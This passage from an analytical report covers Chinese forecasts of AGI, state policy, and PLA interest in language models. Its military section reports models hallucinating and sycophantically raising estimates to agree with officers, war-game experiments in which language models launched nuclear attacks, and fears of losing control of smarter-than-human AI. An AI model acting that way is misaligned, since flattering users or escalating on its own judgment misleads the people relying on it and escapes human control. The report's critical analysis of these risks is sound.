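The survey answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents as a whole gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance of automating every job only within about 120 years. The two conditions are almost the same, since a job consists of tasks. A new survey in China would need to use a single definition and ask how likely AI is to meet it by particular years.

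### Why people give the dates they do

Founders who need money have a reason to promise AGI soon, but Liang had no plans to raise money in 2024, and in 2026 he didn't give investors a date for the next breakthrough, though they would presumably have liked one. That makes his uncertainty easier to believe. Lee and Robin Li both run companies that sell applications, and their dates suit their businesses. Lee's customers have a reason to buy agents now if AI will soon do most tasks, while Li's have little reason to wait for AGI if it is more than a decade away. Li may still have meant what he said, since he complained in the same talk that AI was improving too slowly.

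Political caution probably affects what scientists say about AGI less than one might expect. Logogram argues that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat an official message, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. The date of AGI seems to be such a subject. The leadership's silence about the date is harder to interpret. Geopolitechs observes that some Americans respond to it by imagining a secret Chinese version of the Manhattan Project. But officials would keep quiet about dates whether they had such a project or were mainly interested in putting AI into factories.

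### Forecasts outside China

Forecasters outside China disagree about as much. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still a decade away. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that Karpathy was thinking of agents one could treat like an employee or an intern. This is close to Liang's example of a new employee who learns the job.

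Patel became much more optimistic in November 2026, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicts AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Rob Wiblin, another podcaster, thinks the evidence from 2026 is less decisive than it looks, because models still struggle with messy real-world work. He points to experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop and have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

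Patel's date is earlier than most of the Chinese ones, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Five of the seven Chinese estimates were made in 2024, when no Chinese laboratory had released a model like R1 and AI had not solved any famous open problems. Lee's estimate, the only one made in 2026, is slightly earlier than Patel's but is for a less demanding standard.

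## AGI as a source of national power

People who disagree about how to build AGI often disagree about what would make a country strong in it. If scaling leads to AGI, the advantage goes to countries with the most chips, electricity and capital. If AGI needs a body, factories and robots matter more. If it needs a better architecture, original theory and talented researchers matter more. People who care more about using AI than about reaching AGI think a country's strength depends on how widely its companies and officials use AI.

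### Who connects a route with national strength

Zhang Zhihua (2023), a machine-learning researcher at Peking University, comes close to linking scaling with national strength. He wrote in April 2023 that AGI needs so much computing power and data that independent developers might give up, and he proposed a large national platform for them to share. He concluded that a country as big as China must have people who are really building AGI models.

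Deng Zhonghan, an engineer who founded the chip company Vimicro, told China Electronics News in March 2024 that competition in the age of AI is about computing power, and that chips are the key to it. He was asking for state support for AI chips, not arguing for a route to AGI, so counting him as a supporter of scaling is only an inference.

Beijing's city government calls embodied AI an important technical path to AGI in the drafting note (起草说明) to its 2025–2027 plan for the field. It expects China to lead because of its supply chains and its many possible uses for robots. It also admits that the algorithms are still unsettled, the hardware is expensive and the products are hard to commercialise.

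Zhu Songchun links architecture with theory and talent. In the January 2025 interview, Yuan quotes him calling "independence of thought" (思想自主) a prerequisite for innovation in science and technology. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *What CPPCC members say* that a year earlier he had called AGI "a key battlefield in global technological competition" and concluded that China must train more talented people.

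The National Natural Science Foundation of China gives a similar reason for funding new theory. In its 2023 guide to a programme on explainable and general AI, the foundation asks for methods that don't depend on large amounts of labelled data, and says the programme should support China's leading position in international technological competition. The concern about labelled data only partly applies to language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text.

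In March 2024, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, described two battles with the United States, one over foundation models and one over specialised applications (ChinaTalk, *Two Sessions on AI*). He thought China needed more time to catch up in the first. An August article in China Electronics News (2026) goes further and says that global competition has already moved from technical performance to whole industrial ecosystems. Neither argument depends on anyone building AGI.

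Many of these views suit the people who hold them. The engineer who emphasizes chips founded a chip company, and the city that emphasizes robots wants a robot industry. People who start from what China does well can also easily settle on the route to AGI that is most convenient for China. Its supply chains, for example, are a good reason to build robots, but they aren't evidence that intelligence needs a body.

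### Zhu's proposal of March 2023

Zhu made the boldest claim for AGI as a national asset at the March 2023 meeting of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). He is a member of this national advisory body, which takes proposals from its members but doesn't make laws or set budgets. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates a press report of his remarks.

Zhu proposed that China raise AGI to the level of a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), the programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. He called AGI the strategic high ground of the next ten to twenty years and compared its influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. He said that if China were the first to build a truly general intelligent entity, it would have the "ace in the hole" of international competition.

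He asked the government to plan domestically controlled clusters of AGI research, industry and investment funds. To show that China was falling behind, he cited Microsoft's investment of more than $3 billion in OpenAI, with another $10 billion to come, and more than $2 billion of American spending on university laboratories. He cited Microsoft's investment even though it was going into language models, which he considered the wrong route to AGI.

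Zhu's comparison of AGI with the atomic bomb gives his argument limited support. China tested its first bomb in 1964, 19 years after the United States. Its scientists knew that such a weapon was possible, and the bomb was valuable to China even though several other countries already had one. Zhu was asking China to be the first to build something that nobody had built. If AGI resembled the bomb, coming second might be good enough, but his remark about the ace suggests that being first is decisive. In that case, the nuclear programme is a poor precedent.

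Other delegates made more limited requests. Liu Qingfeng, the president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, wanted a public computing platform for large models and said China could control its own future in the field only by using domestic technology. Kou Gang, a professor in Chengdu, wanted to connect the country's computing centres into one network, because some were busy while others stood idle. Both wanted to help China catch up in large models, whereas Zhu wanted it to win a race to AGI.

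### Why a critic of language models claims the most for AGI

Zhu can think little of language models and still expect a great deal from AGI because he defines AGI as a system that finds its own tasks and acts from its own values. Such a machine could run a laboratory or part of a city without waiting for instructions, so it would add far more to a country's strength than a chatbot would. Someone who thinks AGI will be an improved language model may expect something more like a very useful tool. Zhu told the CPPCC that AGI would disrupt industry, social governance and military affairs, among other fields.

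In March 2023 OpenAI was clearly ahead in language models, but if those models didn't lead to AGI, as Zhu argued, China could still hope to get there first. He therefore had more reason than Liu or Kou to present AGI as a prize that China could win.

He also had an institutional interest in saying so, because his institute, BIGAI, would benefit directly if the state treated AGI as a national mission. BIGAI is a non-profit that Beijing's city government helped to set up, with support from the science and education ministries. In a 2026 brochure, it describes its research model as the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), an official phrase for mobilising the country's resources behind a goal. Professors explore ideas at universities, BIGAI combines the results into one system, and joint laboratories with leading companies put it to use.

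Zhu may be sincere, but this interest is a reason not to treat the strength of his language as evidence of how powerful AGI would be.

The brochure also presents companies in BIGAI's network that expect to make money by supplying computing power, although Zhu says that Americans exaggerate its importance. One builds and runs computing centres. Another is developing what it calls the world's first chip designed for AGI, and advertises that the chip will run transformers and suit very large mixture-of-experts models.

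His public language has moved closer to the government's economic priorities, with claims about productivity that are much more modest than a comparison with the atomic bomb. In March 2024 he described AGI as a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term for growth driven by advanced technology. BIGAI now says that its agents work in more than 20 industries and that one for schools has made lesson preparation 40% more efficient.

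### Liang's picture of China as the largest producer

Liang Wenfeng expects AGI to be at least as capable as Zhu does, but he envisions a much less dramatic role for China. In May 2026 he told DeepSeek's investors that Chinese companies would probably have the "largest output" (产量最大) in a global division of labour. According to National Business Daily, his reasons were that China should have the most production capacity, including for chips, and has the most electricity. He also expected Chinese companies to make AI cheaper than anyone else, as they have with many other goods, and thought buyers might see little difference between Chinese and American versions.

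This was a forecast about companies, and Liang did not present it as a national strategy. He also said that anyone who tried to keep all the benefits of AI would be abandoned by history. One can plausibly infer that large, cheap output would give China power. Foreign companies that built their products on Chinese models might find switching expensive, and China would have more influence over technical standards.

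The forecast is somewhat at odds with the chip shortage Liang described at the same meeting. China's capacity to produce AI might become the largest in the world, but it was not when he spoke.

Cheap electricity would not lower the price of AI much. Suppose a server with eight Nvidia chips costs 3 million yuan, draws 10 kilowatts and runs continuously for five years. It would use 438,000 kilowatt-hours. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 263,000 yuan, or 9% of the server's price. By Liang's count, it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, so electricity would matter more with Huawei's chips if each drew as much power as an Nvidia chip. Plentiful power is useful mainly because it lets a country run a very large number of chips, including inefficient ones.

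Beijing has begun to measure AI much as Liang describes it, as factory output. The city's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to raise the number of tokens produced per kilowatt-hour of electricity from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would then cost 0.03 yuan instead of 0.12. The plan classes this target as "expected", whereas its target for data centre energy efficiency is binding.

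Liang's view also depends on several countries remaining able to make AI about equally well. His roadmap includes a model that develops its successor. If an American laboratory built such a model much earlier than anyone in China, its lead might grow, and being the cheapest producer of the second-best model would bring China much less influence. Liang expects the change to be gradual, which would give followers time to catch up.

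### From the Politburo to the AI Plus policy

In April 2023, less than two months after Zhu's proposal, the Politburo concluded that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" and also consider risk prevention, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. GovAI saw this as a change because the 2017 AI plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems.

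The sentence commits the state to very little, since it contains no date, budget or technical route, and it came from a meeting about the economy. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* translates the surrounding passage, where the leaders call for an industrial system based on the real economy, self-reliance in technology, and further progress in electric vehicles. ChatGPT is a more obvious explanation for the mention of AGI at that moment than Zhu's proposal is.

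Beijing's measures of May 2023 are much more specific. In the official English version, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) lists 21 measures for the "AGI sector". The first three are about computing power, the next three about data, and the next four about large models. Measure 11 is about new routes, namely "general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence, and brain-inspired intelligence".

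Zhu may have influenced that measure. In the fuller translation by Hannas and colleagues, it also calls for a unified theoretical framework, rating and testing standards, and programming languages, all of which BIGAI works on. The city may well have written part of measure 11 with the institute in mind, in which case the measure would support a particular organisation as well as hedge against the failure of language models.

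Six other measures promote the use of "AGI technologies" in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, driving and city management. One intended use in finance is customer support. The city could not have been planning to use human-level AI for this in 2023, so the term must mean general-purpose AI here. The measures commit Beijing to providing computing power and data for the models that already existed, and to exploring other routes as a secondary effort.

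At the China Development Forum on 24 March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology, made the best-known official call for pursuing several routes to AGI. According to the forum's summary of his speech, he wanted China to "explore the development of AGI by multiple paths" (多路径探索通用人工智能的发展). Hannas and colleagues cite the speech as evidence that the government recognises the need for alternatives to language models.

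In the same speech, however, Wu said that breakthroughs in large models had opened the way to AGI and that they had become the mainstream technical route. He expected the different approaches to merge and bring AGI sooner, so he was not asking China to look for a replacement for large models. A vice minister's speech also does not bind the government to fund anything.

Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, the first on the subject since 2018. Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), does not mention AGI. Xi told officials to "persist in being self-reliant" and "be strongly oriented toward applications". He said China would need breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to win superiority in AI, and he wanted the country to master high-end chips and basic software.

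Supporters of almost any route to AGI could cite part of Xi's speech. Zhu could point to basic theory, Liang to chips and Robin Li to applications. But Xi's instructions on chips and software were concrete enough for officials to fund and measure, whereas he did not say which kind of AI the new theory should produce.

The AI Plus policy of August 2025 contains the clearest targets. The State Council wants the adoption rate of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not say whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices, so officials will have some freedom in judging whether they have met the targets. AGI is not among the policy's stated goals. In a paragraph on improving models, the State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation", which researchers could cite in a funding application whether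 they want to replace the transformer or make it more efficient.

Later policies have mostly followed the adoption targets. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats the 90% target and adds a goal of building an AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

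### The five-year plan and the draft export controls

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives AGI more prominence, but only in one clause. According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". In the same sentence, the plan encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. The plural "paths" comes from the translation, since the Chinese 路径 can mean one path or several. Wu's phrase and the one in AI Plus are more clearly plural because both include 多 ("many").

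Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The previous plan dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that the new plan is the first since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports. The new plan was therefore likely to mention AGI even if the government's ambitions had changed very little.

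The clause commits the state to exploration, which could mean anything from a few research grants to a large programme. The plan uses stronger language on applications, directing officials to carry out AI Plus in full and seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's use in industry. AI-related industries should grow to more than 10 trillion yuan under the plan, according to China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*.

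The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 are meant to keep technology in China rather than develop it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

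These rules would suit a country that wants to sell a lot of AI while keeping some of the knowledge needed to make it. That fits Liang's picture fairly well, although the ministry said it also aimed to prevent misuse. The draft is also evidence that officials do not regard today's models as a dead end, since they would otherwise have less reason to protect them.

### Hedging or productivity

The references to multiple paths and the state's funding choices both support Hannas and colleagues' view that the state is hedging across routes to AGI. The state funds BIGAI and the Natural Science Foundation's programme on general AI. In their study of Wuhan, Hannas and colleagues also describe a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI" that a state institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT's release.

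The other reading is that the government mainly wants higher productivity and less dependence on foreign technology. This reading explains why the numerical targets are for adoption, industrial output and efficiency. Brookings likewise attributes the variety of China's AI development partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's policy focus. None of the national documents sets a deadline or budget for AGI or contains anything like the crash programme that Zhu asked for in 2023. Even the Wuhan platform's immediate aim was to put AI into local industry, science and commerce.

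A government can do both, but more of the state's promises concern productivity and self-reliance. Chinese plans often list many promising technologies together, so a brief mention of multiple paths is weak evidence of a strategy. The state does hedge in its research funding, but the documents don't show how much money goes to each route, so they can't establish that hedging is a national priority.

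The government has no firm view on AGI, but its policy could still help scaling more than the alternatives it says it wants to explore. Self-reliance means more Chinese chips, and under the five-year plan officials must also study how to build very large computing clusters and plan green electricity and computing power together. Work on robots and simulated children would benefit from these measures, but the laboratories that train large language models need them most.

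## AGI as a source of military power

The Chinese military is interested in AI whether or not it leads to AGI. Most military authors write about using AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and control drones, and the language models that military units have tried to buy are mainly for this kind of work. A few authors ask what would happen to war if machines became as intelligent as people. The fullest discussion comes from two researchers at the National Defense University, who expect AGI to be far more disruptive than today's AI but doubt that anyone could safely rely on it.

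### Doctrine and opinion

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in three stages. According to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), mechanisation added machinery, informatisation added networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. Chinese leaders and authoritative government sources use this scheme, so it counts as official doctrine. The PLA's core operational concept is to use AI to find the weak points in an enemy's military system and strike them precisely, which a machine could do without being generally intelligent.

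China also bars AI from leading the armed forces, according to Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post. When scientists at the National Defense University built a "virtual commander" for war games, they gave it supreme command only inside a laboratory.

Most military writing about AI is opinion. Much of it appears in PLA Daily (解放军报), the military's official newspaper, whose editors check that articles fit military and Party positions. A signed article there shows that an opinion is acceptable, but not that commanders have adopted it. The newspaper often prints only the writers' names, which can make their standing hard to judge. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed about 370 of its articles on military theory. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, found that the writers had high hopes for AI but also acknowledged risks such as escalation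 and loss of control.

### Large models as staff officers

In a November 2026 PLA Daily article, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding how intelligentized warfare changes cognition"), Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng argue for using AI in command. They write that commanders used to piece together scarce reports but now have more data than anyone can read. AI would filter it, look for hidden connections and keep the picture of the battlefield up to date. Commanders could also ask a large model to compare their situation with past wars and exercises. People would make the qualitative judgements and leave the calculations to machines.

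Because the best plan keeps changing in a fast battle, Zhang and Meng also recommend that commanders quickly list the possible plans, estimate the odds and cost of each, and choose the most adaptable.

Suppose a staff officer must decide where to position a reserve force. The enemy may cross a river at a northern or a southern bridge, and the reports are incomplete. A drone detected vehicles in the north before cloud hid them, but intercepted radio messages weakly suggest a southern crossing. The officer asks a model for courses of action, and it estimates a 60% chance of a northern crossing.

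| Where the reserve waits | Success if the enemy crosses in the north | Success if the enemy crosses in the south | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern bridge | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Southern bridge | 20% | 90% | 48% |
| Between the bridges | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Waiting between the bridges has the best overall chance, though it is not the best plan for either crossing. A competent officer could do this calculation without AI. The model would help more if there were thousands of reports and dozens of plans, or if it suggested a plan that nobody had considered, as Zhang and Meng hope it will.

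Researchers at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, have tried to build an assistant for military planning and decisions. Gao, Shen and colleagues' *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (2024) surveyed military uses of large models and the obstacles to them. *Aiwu Large Model+*, by the same group, then described a prototype. The group tested how well it understood military terms and handled several kinds of input, and extended it to give orders to crewed and uncrewed platforms.

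Probasco and colleagues write that decision-support systems are especially important to the PLA because it sees them as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But those weaknesses also make officers less likely to notice when a system is wrong.

### Reasons to distrust the models

In the example, the officer should move the reserve to the northern bridge if the chance of a northern crossing is above about 71%. If the model invented a second sighting in the north and raised its estimate of that chance to 95%, it would recommend the move and put the chance of success at about 87%. The real chance of success would still be 62%, eight points lower than for waiting between the bridges.

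Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and colleagues (2024), from the Academy of Military Sciences and two universities, tried to reduce this kind of error, called hallucination. They write in *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知* ("Open-source intelligence cognition driven by large language models") that hallucination makes the models they considered too unreliable to use directly on military open-source intelligence. They further trained LLaMA-13B, which Meta had released, on about 100,000 dialogue records. The resulting model, ChatBIT, beat Vicuna, another 13-billion-parameter model, on every measure they used.

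Those measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. If the right answer is "the ship carries 24 missiles" and a model outputs "the ship carries 42 missiles", four of the five words match. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) says ChatBIT appeared successful in demonstrations. But a high score for overlapping words is poor evidence that the researchers solved the problem they had set themselves.

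A model can also mislead an officer without inventing anything. Liu Zhen reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that a PLA Daily article called models' tendency to agree with their users a "severe threat". If the officer says an attack in the north seems likely, a model whose training rewarded agreement could raise its estimate above 71%.

In a November 2026 PLA Daily article, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping how combat systems evolve with AI"), Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng worry that nobody can fully trace how a model reaches its conclusions. Staff might not notice a mistake in time, find its cause or establish who was responsible. They propose thorough testing, human checkpoints, and a rule that hands a decision to people when the system's confidence is low. That rule would not have caught the model's mistake at the bridges, because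 the model was 95% confident.

Commanders with better sensors still receive incomplete reports. In June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao argued in PLA Daily's *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command") that too much information can create new kinds of fog, and that commanders must still be able to decide without waiting for certainty. Another PLA Daily article, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), adds that AI has hidden uncertainty within every link of the chain of command. A 60% estimate on a screen, for example, can look much more exact than the two doubtful reports it is based on.

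Some authors worry less about a shortage of data. Sheng and colleagues say that wars, exercises and tests now produce it on an unprecedented scale. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so much of its own data must come from exercises. A model trained on exercise data would learn how Chinese officers play the enemy, which may differ from how the real enemy behaves.

Military authors give two reasons for keeping people in charge. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that a PLA Daily article published on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain a tool. That argument depends on what AI can do, so it might no longer hold if AI improves. In December 2026, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms") also stressed that people bear the final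 responsibility for decisions in war. This could be a reason to keep a human commander even if AGI made better decisions.

### The claim that AGI would be decisive

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily published an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, titled *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in an English translation on LessWrong. By AGI they clearly mean human-level AI. The translator points out that they write 通用人工智能 once and then use the English abbreviation. Both work at the university's College of Joint Operations, which trains senior commanders. Hu is a professor who held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Their backgrounds give the article more weight than most, though it is still their opinion.

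Rong and Hu expect AGI to react faster than people, know more, and above all speed up science and technology. They think it would make swarms of autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against, and that a much weaker side might never get a chance to act. They disagree with people who think large models only improve existing weapons, and who compare the excitement about them with past exaggerated hopes for cyberwarfare.

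This comes close to saying that the first country with AGI would have a decisive advantage, but Rong and Hu phrase much of it as questions and do not predict that that country will win. Zhu Songchun, a civilian, made a bolder claim in 2023 when he called AGI the "ace in the hole" of international competition.

AGI could improve the officer's decision at the river only to a limited extent. If the reports supported no more than a 60% estimate, it would also recommend waiting between the bridges, with a 70% chance of success. Even if it knew where the enemy would cross, the chance would rise only to 90%. It might extract more information from the reports, send the drone back to the right place or invent a better plan. But a decisive advantage would more likely come from making thousands of such decisions faster than the enemy, or from designing better weapons.

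The effect on research is therefore the most important part of Rong and Hu's argument. It resembles Liang Wenfeng's expectation that models will help build their successors. However, a country's lead would also have to last long enough for it to manufacture the new weapons and train people to use them.

*军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), an October 2026 article in PLA Daily, argues that technical superiority does not automatically become fighting power. It argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone, because armies also had to change their organisation, tactics and command. This fits tanks better than nuclear weapons, since the United States dropped two atomic bombs within a month of its first test, using bombers it already had. The argument is therefore stronger if AGI has to work through an army's existing units than if it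 produces a new weapon that is powerful by itself.

Sheng and colleagues also doubt that an advantage established before a war would last. They think that the longer a war continues, the more it favors the side whose combat system improves faster. If one side starts with a strength of 100 and improves by 1% a week, while the other starts at 80 and improves by 2%, the second side overtakes the first in week 23. On this view, being first with AGI would be decisive only if it also let a country keep improving faster or win before its enemy caught up.

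Sheng and colleagues expect combat systems to go through three stages. Armies first add AI to existing systems, then reorganise around it, and finally build systems that learn and evolve by themselves. The last stage sounds somewhat like AGI, but they do not use the term. They say that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more it needs human rules and supervision.

### First strikes and loss of control

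Rong and Hu accept that AGI could prevent some wars by helping governments judge each other's strength more accurately. But they warn that it could also make leaders overconfident, and that if attack became much easier than defence, the best defence might be to strike first.

Suppose a government values peace at 100 points, striking first at 60 and being struck first at 10. If its rival will strike with probability p, waiting is worth 100 − 90p on average, so striking first looks better once p is above 44%. If AGI weapons raise the value of striking first to 75 and lower that of being struck to 0, waiting is worth 100 − 100p, and the threshold falls to 25%. Two governments that both prefer peace could then go to war over a much weaker suspicion that the other will strike.

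Rong and Hu also question whether AGI could serve as the ultimate deterrent. They think its deterrent effect will be much weaker if a country does not let it fire weapons, but letting it do so means a machine will decide whether people live or die. They cite an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in war games even from a neutral posture. The translator identifies it as a paper presented in 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's models and even weaker evidence about AGI. More broadly, they worry that people may be unable to control something more intelligent than themselves. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and that China must guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

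The translator found no visible debate in response to the article and says that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek. Sheng and colleagues wrote about loss of control again in November 2026, but in the context of autonomous weapons. They think such weapons could make wars start more easily and want international rules to limit them.

Civilian scholars have also warned of escalation. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in US armaments on China-US strategic stability"), argue that American military AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and start an arms race. They want China to improve its own AI-enabled forces and promote global rules. These aims conflict to some extent, because a Chinese build-up would presumably worsen any arms race that American military AI started.

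Alongside this caution, there is pressure to adopt AI faster. Liu Zhen reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a PLA Daily commentary called for this in 2026, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. According to the commentary, the campaign was the first war in which AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations.

### Beliefs about the route to AGI

Rong and Hu call large language models "a representative form of AGI". This lets them treat experiments on language models as evidence about AGI, including the war games that ended in nuclear attacks. Zhu could object that those models have no goals or values of their own, so the experiments are weak evidence of how real AGI would behave. Rong and Hu also claim that AGI cannot grasp the practical side of war, which resembles the view that text can't replace experience. This claim is hard to reconcile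 with their expectation that AGI will transform the battlefield.

Zhang and Meng treat AI as a "cognitive tool". Their argument does not depend on language models improving further or leading to AGI, because current models can filter reports and compare plans.

Other military authors expect more from embodied AI, which controls a physical machine. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation report, cites a paper on embodied AI in unmanned combat systems from the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy. According to the report, experts at the academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and its "more compact" V3 more suitable, though V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

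The comparison of sizes must be mistaken, because R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, each would take up about 336 gigabytes, so a small drone would need one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. A drone can benefit from AI for vision and steering whether or not general intelligence requires a body.

None of these military authors argues that AI's military value depends on which route leads to AGI, but the route could affect how useful AGI would be to an army. The self-directed AGI that Zhu wants might do more without instructions, but it would be harder to fit into a chain of command, and commanders would more easily accept a language model that acts only on orders.

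### What the military has tried to buy

Probasco and colleagues conducted the largest study of PLA demand for AI. They used keyword searches and a language model to collect more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They also used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals where necessary. The requests include systems for predicting political events, supporting targeting decisions and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once.

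Most of the budgets were small, and many projects had only three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count requests by type of AI, so it is unclear how many of the 9,000 were for language models. The collection also leaves out classified documents and ends just before DeepSeek released R1. Other researchers can't easily check the examples, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

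Most of the evidence on DeepSeek comes from 2025. Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that named its models. At about 25,000 notices a day, the procurement platform would post more than four million in six months, so these were a tiny share of what the PLA wanted to buy. Private companies won most of the contracts to build tools with DeepSeek.

Reuters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. This evidence is not fully independent. Jamestown had given Reuters its report early, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025) version of the Reuters story.

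McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several requests in more detail.

| Date | What a PLA body requested |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips |
| March 2025 | A cybersecurity training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" |
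| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signals, using versions of DeepSeek and Qwen |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, answering questions, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images |

They use these examples to argue for tighter American export controls, but acknowledge that the documents don't show how widely the PLA uses American chips. The request was for only 16 chips, while DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 in May 2026.

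### From tenders and papers to working systems

A tender shows that a unit wanted something, not that a company delivered a working system or that soldiers use it. Research papers are even weaker evidence of use, and the military papers on DeepSeek contain some doubtful claims. Cheung and Lau cite one that says DeepSeek used about 40% less energy in training than systems like GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this. Other evaluations found that the tests were too small and that results were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress.

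In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) finds that the PLA has shown interest in generative AI for intelligence work and has designed systems, but says only that it has "likely" bought some.

FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles. According to Cheung and Lau, a senior official at the institute that designs some of China's fighter jets has said that his team uses DeepSeek in its research.

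In October 2026, PLA Daily's Zhang Kejin and colleagues visited a Rocket Force brigade that had added AI to its training simulator. The system reproduces real units' movements on a virtual battlefield, provides an intelligent opponent and shows which crews reacted slowly. The reporters do not say whether it uses a language model. Zhang concluded that whoever makes better use of AI will hold the key to winning future wars, which is a claim about using AI rather than about AGI.

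Some products for the military do ordinary work. At a defence exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, a company showed a large-model system for military research that writes, draws, tests prototypes and makes presentation slides. Staff told Guangming Online that the system avoids hallucination because it bases everything on real articles in its own library. That should reduce hallucination, but a model can still misrepresent an article.

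The public evidence is of experiments, training and office work. None of these cases shows a language model helping to command forces in a real operation, though secret systems may exist.

### The founders' silence on military use

The laboratory founders in this debate do not seem to discuss military use in public. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about it. The robots on Liang's staircase are for the home. Zhu has mentioned military affairs, but only as one of several fields that AGI would disrupt.

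A defence contractor can download DeepSeek's models and build a military system without asking or telling the company, so a tender that names DeepSeek does not show that the company took part.
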